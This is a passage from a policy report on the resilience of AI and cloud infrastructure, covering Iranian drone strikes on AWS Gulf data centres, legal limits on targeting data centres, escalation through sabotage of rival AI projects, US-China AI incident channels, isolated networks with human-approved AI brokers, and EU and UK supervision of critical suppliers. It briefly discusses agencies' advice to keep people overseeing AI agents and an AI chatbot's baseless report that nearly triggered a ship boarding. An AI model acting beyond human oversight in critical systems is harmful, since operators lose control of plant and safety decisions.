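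The failures soon affected services used by the public. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists disruptions at three large UAE banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank), two payment firms and Careem, a ride and delivery service. Chan calls the disruption from the drones localised and limited, whereas the October 2025 software error at AWS in Virginia had disrupted services as far away as Britain.

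AWS's design assumed that whatever disabled one zone would seldom reach another. That holds for a fire or a burst pipe, but an air campaign can cover several countries at once, so a war can disable every zone in a region and possibly neighbouring regions too. A bank that ran its services in the UAE and kept its backup in Bahrain would have had damage in both places within the same few days. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, taking the whole region offline.

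AWS did not attribute the damage to drones until late on 2 March, Pacific time, about 36 hours after the first site lost power. That morning its updates still described "a localized power issue", so a distant customer relying on them could have mistaken the attack for a technical fault. This is the reverse of the 1961 and 1967 incidents, in which American officers feared that a technical fault was an attack.

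AWS at first expected the repairs to take at least a day. On 15 September, more than six months later, it announced that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Work continued on the other two UAE zones. One of them had run normally in the first days, and AWS does not explain what happened to it later in the text carried by StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. AWS promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

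Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July that they had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for about three months.

### What Iran said, and what ran at the sites

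Iran's Fars News Agency wrote that Iran had hit the Bahrain site on purpose, to find out how far such centres were helping the enemy's armed forces and spies (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Guards also said that they attacked Amazon for its support of the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Another Iranian agency, Tasnim, then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. By late March the Guards had named 18 companies, among them G42, the UAE's leading AI firm.

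The threats continued in October 2026, when a senior Iranian security official warned that Tehran could strike undersea cables, data centres and AI infrastructure if the American and Israeli offensive resumed, according to Europa Press' *Irán advierte a los países de la región contra "dar recursos* (2026). Days later the speaker of Iran's parliament told governments and investors in the region not to give such companies money, land or energy.

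No public evidence shows that any of the three sites carried military work. The American military uses AWS, and several news organisations reported that it used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, during the strikes on Iran. But Kahn writes that nobody outside knows whether the drones affected any military computing. AWS declined to comment, as a host might whether or not it did military work at the site. Sean Gorman, who runs a US Air Force contractor, said that sensitive government work stays in facilities reserved for the United States, though some contractors' data may have been at the damaged sites.

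Two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew either. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, they suggest three motives that could have combined. The strikes damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. They tested, and might have reduced, whatever military use the sites had. They also made ordinary people feel the war when their payments failed. Only one of these motives depends on military work at the sites, so moving that work elsewhere might not have prevented the attack.

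### When the law allows an attack on a data centre

The law of armed conflict treats every object as either a military objective or civilian. A data centre becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the addition, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards its main rules on targets as binding on all states by custom.

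One military tenant can turn a building with thousands of civilian tenants into a possible target. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) sees a serious case for treating a data centre as a military objective if it materially supports intelligence processing, operational planning or AI-assisted targeting.

The condition about advantage is harder to meet. UNIDIR holds that an attacker should judge the advantage of destroying a site without counting backups elsewhere. This is debatable because a cloud host can move work between cities. If the command's model restarts in another country an hour later, the attacker may have gained very little. If backups do count, a military customer with good ones would weaken the legal case for bombing any one building, but a small clinic that kept its only copy there would still lose it in an attack.

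Before striking, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must treat it as civilian if doubt remains. Taken literally, the Fars statement means that Iran did the reverse, hitting the site to find out what it was for. Verifying what a data centre is used for is also unusually difficult, because hosts do not publish who their clients are or where each client's work runs, and they move work between buildings as demand changes. This secrecy protects customers from spies and thieves, but it also hides whether a building is civilian or military.

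Buzatu worries that fast targeting leaves too little time for such checks. The Washington Post reported that AI-enabled systems helped American forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Reviewing half of them for 15 to 30 minutes each would take 125 to 250 hours, and public reports describe no review staff large enough for that. Fifteen minutes would hardly be enough to establish what a cloud data centre is running.

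Even if the site passes these tests, the attacker may not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. RUSI's researchers would count outages, lost data and the effects on other infrastructure as harm, even if nobody died in the building. Lawyers disagree about data, however. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 guide to the law of cyber operations, records a majority view that data is not an "object", while the Red Cross argues that essential civilian data deserve protection. The permanent losses in Bahrain show that this question has practical consequences. UNIDIR also asks whether military data could itself be a lawful target, which would expose the building that holds it, and whether engineers who keep a shared data centre running might lose their own protection as civilians.

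### Whether the defender must separate military from civilian computing

Defending states must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military objectives away from crowded areas. A defender's failure to do so does not release the attacker from its own duties. It is an open question whether a state must therefore keep its military computing out of buildings that serve civilians.

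The Red Cross recommended something close to this years before the Gulf strikes. Its 2019 position paper on cyber operations listed separating military from civilian networks among the measures that states could consider. The paper presents separation as one way to carry out the duty, and does not make every shared data centre a violation. UNIDIR asks whether feasible precautions would require strict physical separation or extra protection for shared sites, and says that states and companies need to settle who would be responsible. Buzatu goes further and says armed forces should separate their cloud systems as far as feasible, or strictly compartmentalise them where full separation is impossible.

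The word "feasible" lets a state take military needs and practical limits into account. Armed forces buy commercial computing because they can seldom build anything as good as quickly, so a government could argue that separation would weaken its capability too much. A critic could answer with Buzatu's example of South Korea, which already runs a dedicated defence data centre.

The duty is also hard to assign in a case like the Gulf's. Suppose an American command did use the UAE region. The UAE controlled the ground, AWS controlled the building and knew its customers, and the United States decided where its own work ran. The UAE could hardly separate military work from civilian work if it did not know about the military work. RUSI's researchers add that most states do not know which cloud buildings each of their critical services depends on, so they would struggle to protect even their own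 services.

### Three ways such attacks could widen a war

A strike aimed at military computing can cut civilian services, and a government whose citizens cannot pay for food may retaliate harder than the attacker expected. Such a strike would be a civilian counterpart of Acton's incidental attack. Payments and banking did fail in the UAE, but there is no public proof that military computing was involved. It is also hard to tell whether the outages affected any government's decisions, because Iran was hitting many other targets in the Gulf in the same days.

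War can also spread to whichever country holds the data. UNIDIR points out that a military's digital backbone may sit in neutral states, and that an enemy might feel compelled to attack it there. In March, AWS advised customers to shift to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Any military customer that followed this advice would have given an enemy reason to attack the new location. The Gulf strikes are a partial example. The offensive against Iran was American and Israeli, but the UAE and Bahrain became targets because they hosted American bases. Nobody has yet bombed a country with no bases and no part in a war solely because of the data it holds.

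Sabotage of AI training is the most speculative route. A state that fears a rival is about to train a model that would give it a decisive military lead might secretly disable the cooling at the rival's data centre. If the rival's armed forces use models in the same building, their analysts would lose their tools without warning, perhaps during a crisis. Their commanders would know that somebody had attacked a military system but not that the saboteur cared only about the training run. They could mistake the sabotage for the start of a larger attack, a danger Acton calls misinterpreted warning. Nobody is publicly known to have sabotaged a training run in this way. The route also requires the military and training work to share infrastructure. A command that runs its models on its own machines on a closed network would be unaffected by an overheated training hall, unless both drew on the same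 power supply.

### Remote data centres and an escalation ladder

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published a year before the Gulf strikes, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed rules for this kind of sabotage. They expect states to try to stop a rival from acquiring overwhelming power through AI. Each would threaten to disable the other's most dangerous projects. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it can be stable if the rivals manage it well.

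Much of that management consists of preventing misunderstandings. The AI powers would make clear to each other a ladder of hostile acts, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, so that a government that suffered one of these acts could recognise it as a limited act against an AI project. States would also build large AI data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would not kill people living nearby. They would distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, which rivals would have no reason to attack.

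The Gulf case shows a weakness in the advice about location, because distance from a city protects a data centre's neighbours but not its customers. Much of the civilian harm from the UAE strikes came from failed payments, lost data and interrupted services, and would have been the same if the buildings had stood in the desert. Remote sites would help most if they were used only to train models, but developers can use the same chips to train a model one week and to answer customers the next.

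The UAE is now considering a different kind of protection, which is to disperse its data centres. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), the government may replace the planned 26-square-kilometre AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a network of data centres across the country, though the first phase, already under construction, would stay where it is. Dispersal makes the service harder to stop, as with Acton's warning sensors, but it may also put more people near a target, so a government has to weigh one danger against the other.

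Other critics doubt that the stand-off would be stable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, and that threats against a rival's AI projects could provoke a conflict. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that a state could see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to act, or that sabotage would delay the rival for long. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect observation or sharp red lines.

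The objection about observation seems to me the most damaging one for shared data centres, because outsiders cannot see what runs inside. A state that cannot tell a training run from a hospital's chatbot cannot reliably spare the chatbot. Everyone able to escalate would also have to agree to the ladder. Iran, which is not considered a leading AI power, reached the step of physical strikes within two days of the war's start.

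### Whether mutual dependence deters attack

The political scientist Joseph Nye thought shared systems could prevent attacks as well as invite them. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), he listed four ways to discourage an attacker: the threat of punishment, good defences, norms that make an attack shameful, and mutual dependence. Nye called mutual dependence "entanglement", though he meant something different from Acton. If two economies depend on each other, a successful attack badly hurts the attacker too, so a government may hold back even when its victim could neither stop the attack nor retaliate. His main example was China, which would hurt itself by crippling the American economy. He expected much less restraint from a country with few outside ties, such as North Korea.

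Iran resembles Nye's exception more than his rule, so the Gulf strikes do not clearly refute his argument. American sanctions had long kept American cloud companies from serving Iran, so it could destroy their buildings without losing any service of its own. Trade is a stricter test, because the UAE had been one of Iran's largest trading partners and Iran attacked it anyway. A government fighting for survival may care less about lost trade, which would limit Nye's argument to crises in which leaders still have an economy to lose.

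The ties between American companies and the Gulf have not deterred attacks, and such dependence can even attract them. RUSI's researchers note that American technology companies drive much of the growth in the US stock market, so Iran could hope to hurt the American economy by hitting a building in the UAE. The strikes have not ended these ties so far. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite supply delays and much higher insurance costs. Microsoft announced plans in September to invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030, of which $2 billion was new. But one consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about adding to their investments.

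A better test would be the United States and China, whose companies rent space in some of the same Southeast Asian data centres. Either government would damage its own companies by bombing such a building, but not necessarily by secretly tampering with another tenant's rack, so Nye's argument is less reassuring about sabotage than about open attack.

### Channels between governments

Governments that misread a failure can still avoid a war if they can ask each other about it. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are closely matched, though the American one uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

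A near miss may have helped bring this about. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report, based on four sources, about an incident in the spring. An American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. CNN published the story on 18 September, negotiators met two days later, and the agreement followed on 26 September. Neither government has connected the events, so the only evidence of a link is the timing. The incident was caused by a model's error, not a failure of shared infrastructure, but it was the kind of misreading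 that Acton fears.

Little is public about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that official statements do not name who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, and preparations for the dialogue take place through their trade talks. An alert about a military system would therefore have to pass from economic officials to defence officials, unless the two governments arrange a faster route. The two governments set the next round for 27 November.

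The two governments can use the channel only to share facts they already have. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. AWS took about 36 hours to publicly attribute its Gulf outage to drones, and a government waiting for that explanation would have had nothing to share during the hours that mattered most. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure by accident, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not an attack.

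Military officials are working on a separate line. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a joint working group on crisis communication met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. China suspended an earlier line in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, although the line was meant for that kind of dispute. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023, but China used it little afterwards.

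No comparable channel is known to exist between the United States and Iran, and neither the dialogue nor the military line would cover the company that owns a damaged data centre. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office have begun to develop a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, voluntary guidelines that companies and governments would write together on the basis of international law. UNIDIR also wants technology companies that supply armed forces to assess the risk of attack on their sites, as large arms manufacturers may already do. Buzatu proposes a process modelled on the Montreux Document of 2008, in which governments set out how existing law applies to private military companies without creating new obligations. A similar text could specify what a host must tell a government about military work in a shared building, and what the government must tell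 the host before moving such work there.

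## Separating systems and keeping a fallback

A bank in the Gulf could not have stopped Iran's drones, and a hospital can't stop its host from installing a faulty program, but either can decide beforehand how much of its work will stop if its host goes down. It can share less infrastructure with other organisations, or it can keep another way of doing the work. Both options cost money even when nothing goes wrong.

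### Closed networks

Government guidance on separation is most detailed for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers and pumps. *CI Fortify* (2025), from Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, encourages infrastructure operators to be able to cut vital control systems off from all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a programme of the same name in May 2026, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that it wants operators to prepare for "weeks to months" of isolation. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators are to assume they will have no reliable telecoms, internet or suppliers during that time.

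In a joint guide from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners distinguish separation from isolation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no working equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. A network can be isolated if it keeps doing its job when disconnected from everything else. Physical separation doesn't guarantee that a network can be isolated. For example, a control room with its own switches may still stop when cut off, because its machines get the time from an office server or look up each other's names in the company directory. The agencies want operators to move such services, along with login, inside the closed network.

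A power company's substations may be hundreds of kilometres apart. If the company owns the cables between them, it can reserve some fibres for control traffic. If it rents lines, the agencies advise it to encrypt everything and treat the telecom carrier as hostile. Encryption keeps the carrier from reading or altering the traffic, but the substations still lose their connection if the carrier fails. Many companies instead use software to divide one set of switches into several virtual networks. The agencies accept this only as a temporary measure, because an intruder who takes over the switches can remove the division.

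A closed network blocks most of the routes that past intrusions and outages have taken. Tokens like those stolen from Drift are useless against a system that accepts no outside connections. But staff have to carry security fixes in by hand, often on USB drives, so the fixes arrive late and the drives may bring in malicious software. The machine that scans the drives may also be missing its latest updates. Outside specialists can't monitor the network either. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that in October the US National Security Agency advised owners of military control systems to assume that an intruder may already be inside and to keep checking every user and device.

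Isolation also cuts off hosted AI. In the July guide, a fictitious electricity company disconnects in five steps as a threat grows. It first turns off access for remote workers, then remote access from its own offices, then every link between control systems and business systems. After that it cuts the less important links to other companies' control systems, and finally everything else. A hosted assistant would stop receiving new plant data by the third step. An operator that follows this advice therefore has to be able to work for three months without any hosted model.

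### Dedicated regions and customer-held models

A dedicated region lets a customer keep using a hosted model while sharing infrastructure with fewer organisations. An intruder who has taken over a shop's cloud account has no route into the region, and a surge of students using the public service doesn't take its capacity. However, the host usually runs the same software there as elsewhere, so a faulty update can affect the dedicated region too. The region may also depend on services outside it. During the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, Redshift logins worldwide turned out to depend on AWS's Virginia region. A buyer should ask which outside services the region depends on, and whether the host has ever run it while disconnected from them. Hosts generally charge more for such regions and bring new models to them later.

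A customer that holds its own copy of the model also stops depending on the host and the outside network, so only the weights are still shared. But the copy becomes outdated because it has no information about events after its training. When the developer corrects a flaw, the customer has to get, test and install the new version. The software that runs the model also needs repairs, as the flaw in Nvidia's toolkit showed.

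The cost depends mostly on how much the customer uses the model. In *Renting the frontier, owning the core IP*, the consultancy Thoughtworks reports that by September 2026 it was spending $450,000 a month on leading developers' models, and it forecast a bill of $16 million for 2028 if it did nothing. It expects to spend between $6.8 million and $11 million instead by moving suitable work to open-weight models on computers it chooses. These forecasts come from a company that advises others on such matters, and they cover a large volume of work. A hospital that asks a few thousand questions a day would pay for chips that sit idle most of the time.

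### One-way gateways and brokers

Data diodes, which can export logs to a developer, can also carry readings out of a power station while letting nothing in. But many programs won't send data until the receiver replies, and no reply arrives over a one-way link. The July guide warns that a badly installed diode can therefore disrupt operations.

A broker lets AI use a plant's data without an account on the plant's network. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, recommended such designs in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025. In a typical arrangement, the control system sends its readings, on its own schedule, to a server between the plant and the office network. The broker on that server records what arrives and passes on only the readings or summaries that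 the AI needs. The AI's recommendation goes to a person, who decides whether to act on it through the plant's normal change procedure. The grid engineer's assistant could then read a transformer's temperature, but neither it nor an intruder who had taken it over could open a circuit breaker.

The agencies add that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such plants. They advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They also advise operators to ask suppliers where a model runs, whether it works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch it off.

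Bad advice can still pass through a broker. An engineer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may stop reading them closely. The design is also slower than direct control, and if the AI needs a reading that the broker doesn't pass on, someone has to change the broker. Unless the operator reopens the inbound path, the design also rules out the newest use of AI, in which an agent carries out the work itself. In later guidance, issued in May 2026, agencies from five countries advised organisations to introduce such agents in stages and keep people overseeing them (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). All of this guidance is advisory.

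### Real and apparent second suppliers

In October 2026 CISA and four allied agencies advised organisations to spread AI work over several providers so they can reroute it during an outage, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. Switching has become easier. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* cites data from Ramp, an expense management company, showing that more businesses than ever regularly move between model providers. They switch mainly to save money, and the cheaper second model may well run on the same host as the first.

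To find the host, a buyer can start with the list of subcontractors that many suppliers publish because of data-protection law. Looking up who owns the service's network address helps less, since the address often belongs to a filtering company such as Cloudflare. Hosts also change. Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre in May 2026, which a buyer who checked its hosts in April would have missed. A contract that requires the supplier to give notice of a new host is more useful than a single check.

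Two developers with different hosts may still use data centers in the same area, on the same local grid. The customer should ask each developer which region normally handles its requests and which takes over when that one is full. A shared login is easier to trace, because the customer often created it by having staff sign in to both products through one service. The program that switches between models is also shared. One example is LiteLLM, the open-source tool whose compromise led to the Mercor leak.

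Model ancestry is the hardest to trace. Documentation for open-weight models usually names the model they started from, but developers of closed models may not disclose it. A buyer can compare the two models' wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did. Models from rival developers also share many mistakes, so only near-total agreement, like that between the Google and Writer models, is strong evidence of a common ancestor.

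The customer can also block all traffic to the first supplier for an hour and see what else stops. This reveals a shared login service or a program that cannot switch, but not a host that both developers use, because that host is still running. The customer has to rely on documents to find a shared host. If they don't show whether there is one, the customer should assume a value of b well above zero in the beta-factor model.

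Customers with a real second supplier still need to rehearse switching to it. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, simulated 750 failures in which a program moved a conversation from one developer's model to another's. When the program sent only the latest message, the second model almost never used the earlier facts correctly. When it sent the whole conversation, the model did so 99.2% of the time. This comparison favors sending the whole conversation, because the other program discarded the history by design, and both researchers work for a company whose product performs such switches. Their stress test is more informative. With 100 conversations running at once, programs that retried at fixed intervals kept exceeding the second developer's limit on requests and lost all access to the backup. Longer, randomly varied waits solved the problem. Pandey and Singh also note that Amazon's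 and Microsoft's AI services switch between regions automatically, but only within each company's own cloud.

### A control room, from map to fallback

Shelby's *AI Resilience Gap*, written for British financial firms, sets out a five-step method that combines these measures. The regional grid operator from the first section can serve as an example, with invented details.

The first step is to start from the service and map the software it depends on. The July guide adds that operators should list their own critical customers and set a target for each. The operator decides it must keep power flowing to a hospital and a waterworks through a storm. Staff then list the AI uses that contribute to this and find that all four run on one hosted model behind one integrator's login. All four also share one usage allowance, so office staff drafting reports could use up what the control room needs.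 An attacker could use up the allowance on purpose, which *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) lists as a "denial-of-tokens" attack.

The second step is to place each use in the criticality-substitutability matrix. Criticality is high or low, depending on how badly the service would suffer if the AI failed. For substitutability, a component is classed as substitutable if another model could replace it in acceptable time, degradable if the service could carry on with people or simpler software, and irreducible if neither is possible.

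| AI use | Criticality | Without the AI | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alarms in the control room | High | Nothing: the integrator removed the old alarm filter | 1 |
| Listing lines to inspect before a storm | High | Engineers rank the lines by hand | 2 |
| Searching scanned maintenance notes | Low | Nothing: nobody could read them all in time | 3 |
| Drafting shift reports | Low | Another model, or typing | 4 |

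A Tier 1 component needs the board's attention, and the operator needs to work on moving it out of that tier. In this case, the operator could reinstall the old filter on its own machine and keep its rules up to date. A Tier 2 component needs a rehearsed fallback. A Tier 3 component needs monitoring because engineers may start to rely on the notes when ranking lines, which would make the search tool critical without anyone having decided that it should be. A Tier 4 component needs only ordinary care.

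The third step is to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption to a service that the firm can accept. British financial regulators already require firms to set one for each important service. Say the forecast comes 24 hours before the storm, crews need 10 hours to inspect the worst lines, and two engineers need 6 hours to rank the lines by hand. The operator can then wait 24 − 10 − 6 = 8 hours for the assistant to come back. Cloudflare's three-hour outage would have fitted within that time, but the 14-hour AWS outage would not. Since nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last, the engineers should start ranking by hand if the assistant is still down eight hours after the forecast, whatever the supplier promises. If only one engineer still knows how to rank lines and needs 12 hours, the operator can wait only 2 hours.

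Shelby would extend the tolerance to silent degradation. The operator could ask the assistant the same 500 questions with known answers every night, and go back to hand ranking if 40 or more answers are wrong. If errors occur at random, an assistant that is right 95% of the time would reach that threshold by chance about once a year. One that had dropped to 90% would have about a 94% chance of reaching it on the first night. This would detect a decline much faster than having staff check ten answers a day, but for an operator with 300 real questions a day, it would more than double use of the model. It would also detect only the kinds of error that the 500 questions cover.

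The fourth step is to write a fallback plan and keep it on paper. The operator records who may declare the assistant unfit, which engineers rank the lines and where they find the records. In a rehearsal, they might discover that the maintenance records sit behind the same login as the assistant. A monthly printout of the 200 oldest lines would solve this, but the operator needs the rehearsal to find the problem. Similarly, the July guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing them one at a time can miss dependencies they share.

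The fifth step is to consider the supplier as a whole. Losing the hosted model would disrupt four activities on the same night, when the staff who cover for one would be busy covering for the others. The ranking would take two engineers 6 hours, during which they couldn't also watch unsorted alarms. The operator should therefore test the fallbacks at the same time and assign enough staff to run them all at once.

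This method is a proposal, and the paper reports no trial at a real firm. Shelby's examples are stylised and the scores are qualitative. Two careful people could disagree about whether alarm sorting is irreducible or degradable, and the answer changes the tier. The steps borrowed from existing regulation have been used more in practice than the matrix or the tolerance for wrong answers.

### Whether fallbacks work

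Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People have to staff it and practise it. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion piece, similarly distinguishes the authority to overrule an AI system from the ability to work without it. It recommends that control rooms sometimes work with part of their AI switched off.

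The clearest example of manual operation working as a fallback comes from a grid without AI. In December 2015 intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The intruders had damaged the control equipment so badly that some substations still depended on manual switching more than two months later. Recovery relied on crews who still knew how to operate the breakers by hand, and a more automated grid might not have them.

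Skills fade, but unevenly. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. Most could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. These results suggest that the grid operator's engineers may remember how to reset a breaker for longer than they remember how to decide which line matters most.

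Evidence on suppliers' own recoveries is also mixed. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined high-severity incidents in Microsoft's AI services and used 156 of them to check its classification. Automatic monitoring caught about 74%, and about 28% needed an urgent software fix. Operators eased many of the others by rerouting requests or adding capacity. A customer that can tolerate the disruption is therefore often best off waiting, but the supplier's own monitoring may miss about a quarter of incidents. A planned switch to a fallback can also go wrong, as it did at AWS's support centre in October 2025.

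Changing suppliers takes longer than an outage. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, though that was a deadline and not a measured time. Neither Shelby nor the agencies behind the December 2025 guidance give timings from operators who practised without their AI. An operator can measure this itself by having two engineers rehearse for one day each quarter, which takes eight engineer-days a year. The rehearsal would show whether the ranking takes 6 hours or 12.

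Keeping enough staff is harder than keeping them trained. If an assistant handles 70% of a hospital's routine calls and the hospital cuts its call staff to match, the remaining staff can answer only 30% of the calls when the assistant fails, however skilled they are. The American Hospital Association (2026) has relayed CISA's advice to practise working manually, but practice does not replace the missing staff. Such a hospital has to decide in advance which calls it will answer during a failure.

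RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) describes how American states had to bring back retired programmers during the pandemic to keep unemployment payments running, because few younger ones knew the old language COBOL. It proposes a reserve of critical workers, with paid training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, and regular drills. RAND acknowledges that such a reserve is inefficient by design, like a backup generator. A utility that pays for a reserve has higher costs than one that doesn't, and most of the benefit goes to the public, so RAND argues that governments will have to organise it.

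## Public rules for suppliers that many depend on

Governments have gone furthest in finance. Regulators in the European Union and Britain first made each bank answer for its own suppliers. But a bank can't inspect Amazon's data centres thoroughly, and it doesn't know how many of its competitors rely on the same ones, so regulators now supervise some suppliers directly as well.

### The European Union's list

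The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025 and works on two levels. On the first, every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists notice of incidents, continuity plans, audits and termination rights among the terms these contracts must contain. This level already reaches AI developers through individual contracts, because a bank that buys a model from OpenAI needs the same terms as it does from any other technology supplier.

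At the second level, the three European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it themselves. They consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, how far those firms' critical functions depend on it, and how hard it would be to replace. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the agencies collected the firms' registers, assessed the candidates with national regulators and let the suppliers reply. Because the registers came from firms across the sector, the agencies could see more of it than any one bank can.

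On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical technology suppliers to the financial sector. The list includes the cloud hosts Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Equinix, which rents out space in data centres, and Bloomberg, which sells market data. Cloudflare, whose network failed the same day, is not on the list. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) suggested that overseers could watch companies left off the list by checking how the designated suppliers manage their subcontractors. That would miss a traffic-filtering company that banks hire directly.

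Overseers can demand yearly risk analyses and reports and send inspection teams, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. They can fine a supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months. But overseers can only recommend changes to how the supplier runs its service. If it refuses, they can publish the refusal, and as a last resort national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is weaker because suppliers are on the list partly for being hard to replace.

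No company that mainly develops AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is on the list. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably qualify, but gave no date. Google and Microsoft also develop models, so the distinction between developer and host is not always clear. The distinction matters most when a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. The overseers can then examine how Amazon runs the service but have little control over Anthropic's decisions to change or retire the model.

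### The British regime

In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties, usually on the advice of the financial regulators. The test is whether a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as the first four, which came under supervision on 13 July 2026. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Form3 runs its payment service on several clouds at once so that payments continue when one cloud fails.

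The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that the regulators can make rules for these suppliers, gather information from them and enforce the rules. This goes further than the EU's power to recommend, but the scope is narrower because the rules cover only services that matter to the whole financial system. Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* notes that the Treasury also designates one legal entity within each corporate group. A model that Google sells through its cloud therefore comes under supervision only if the regulators count it among the services that matter to the whole system.

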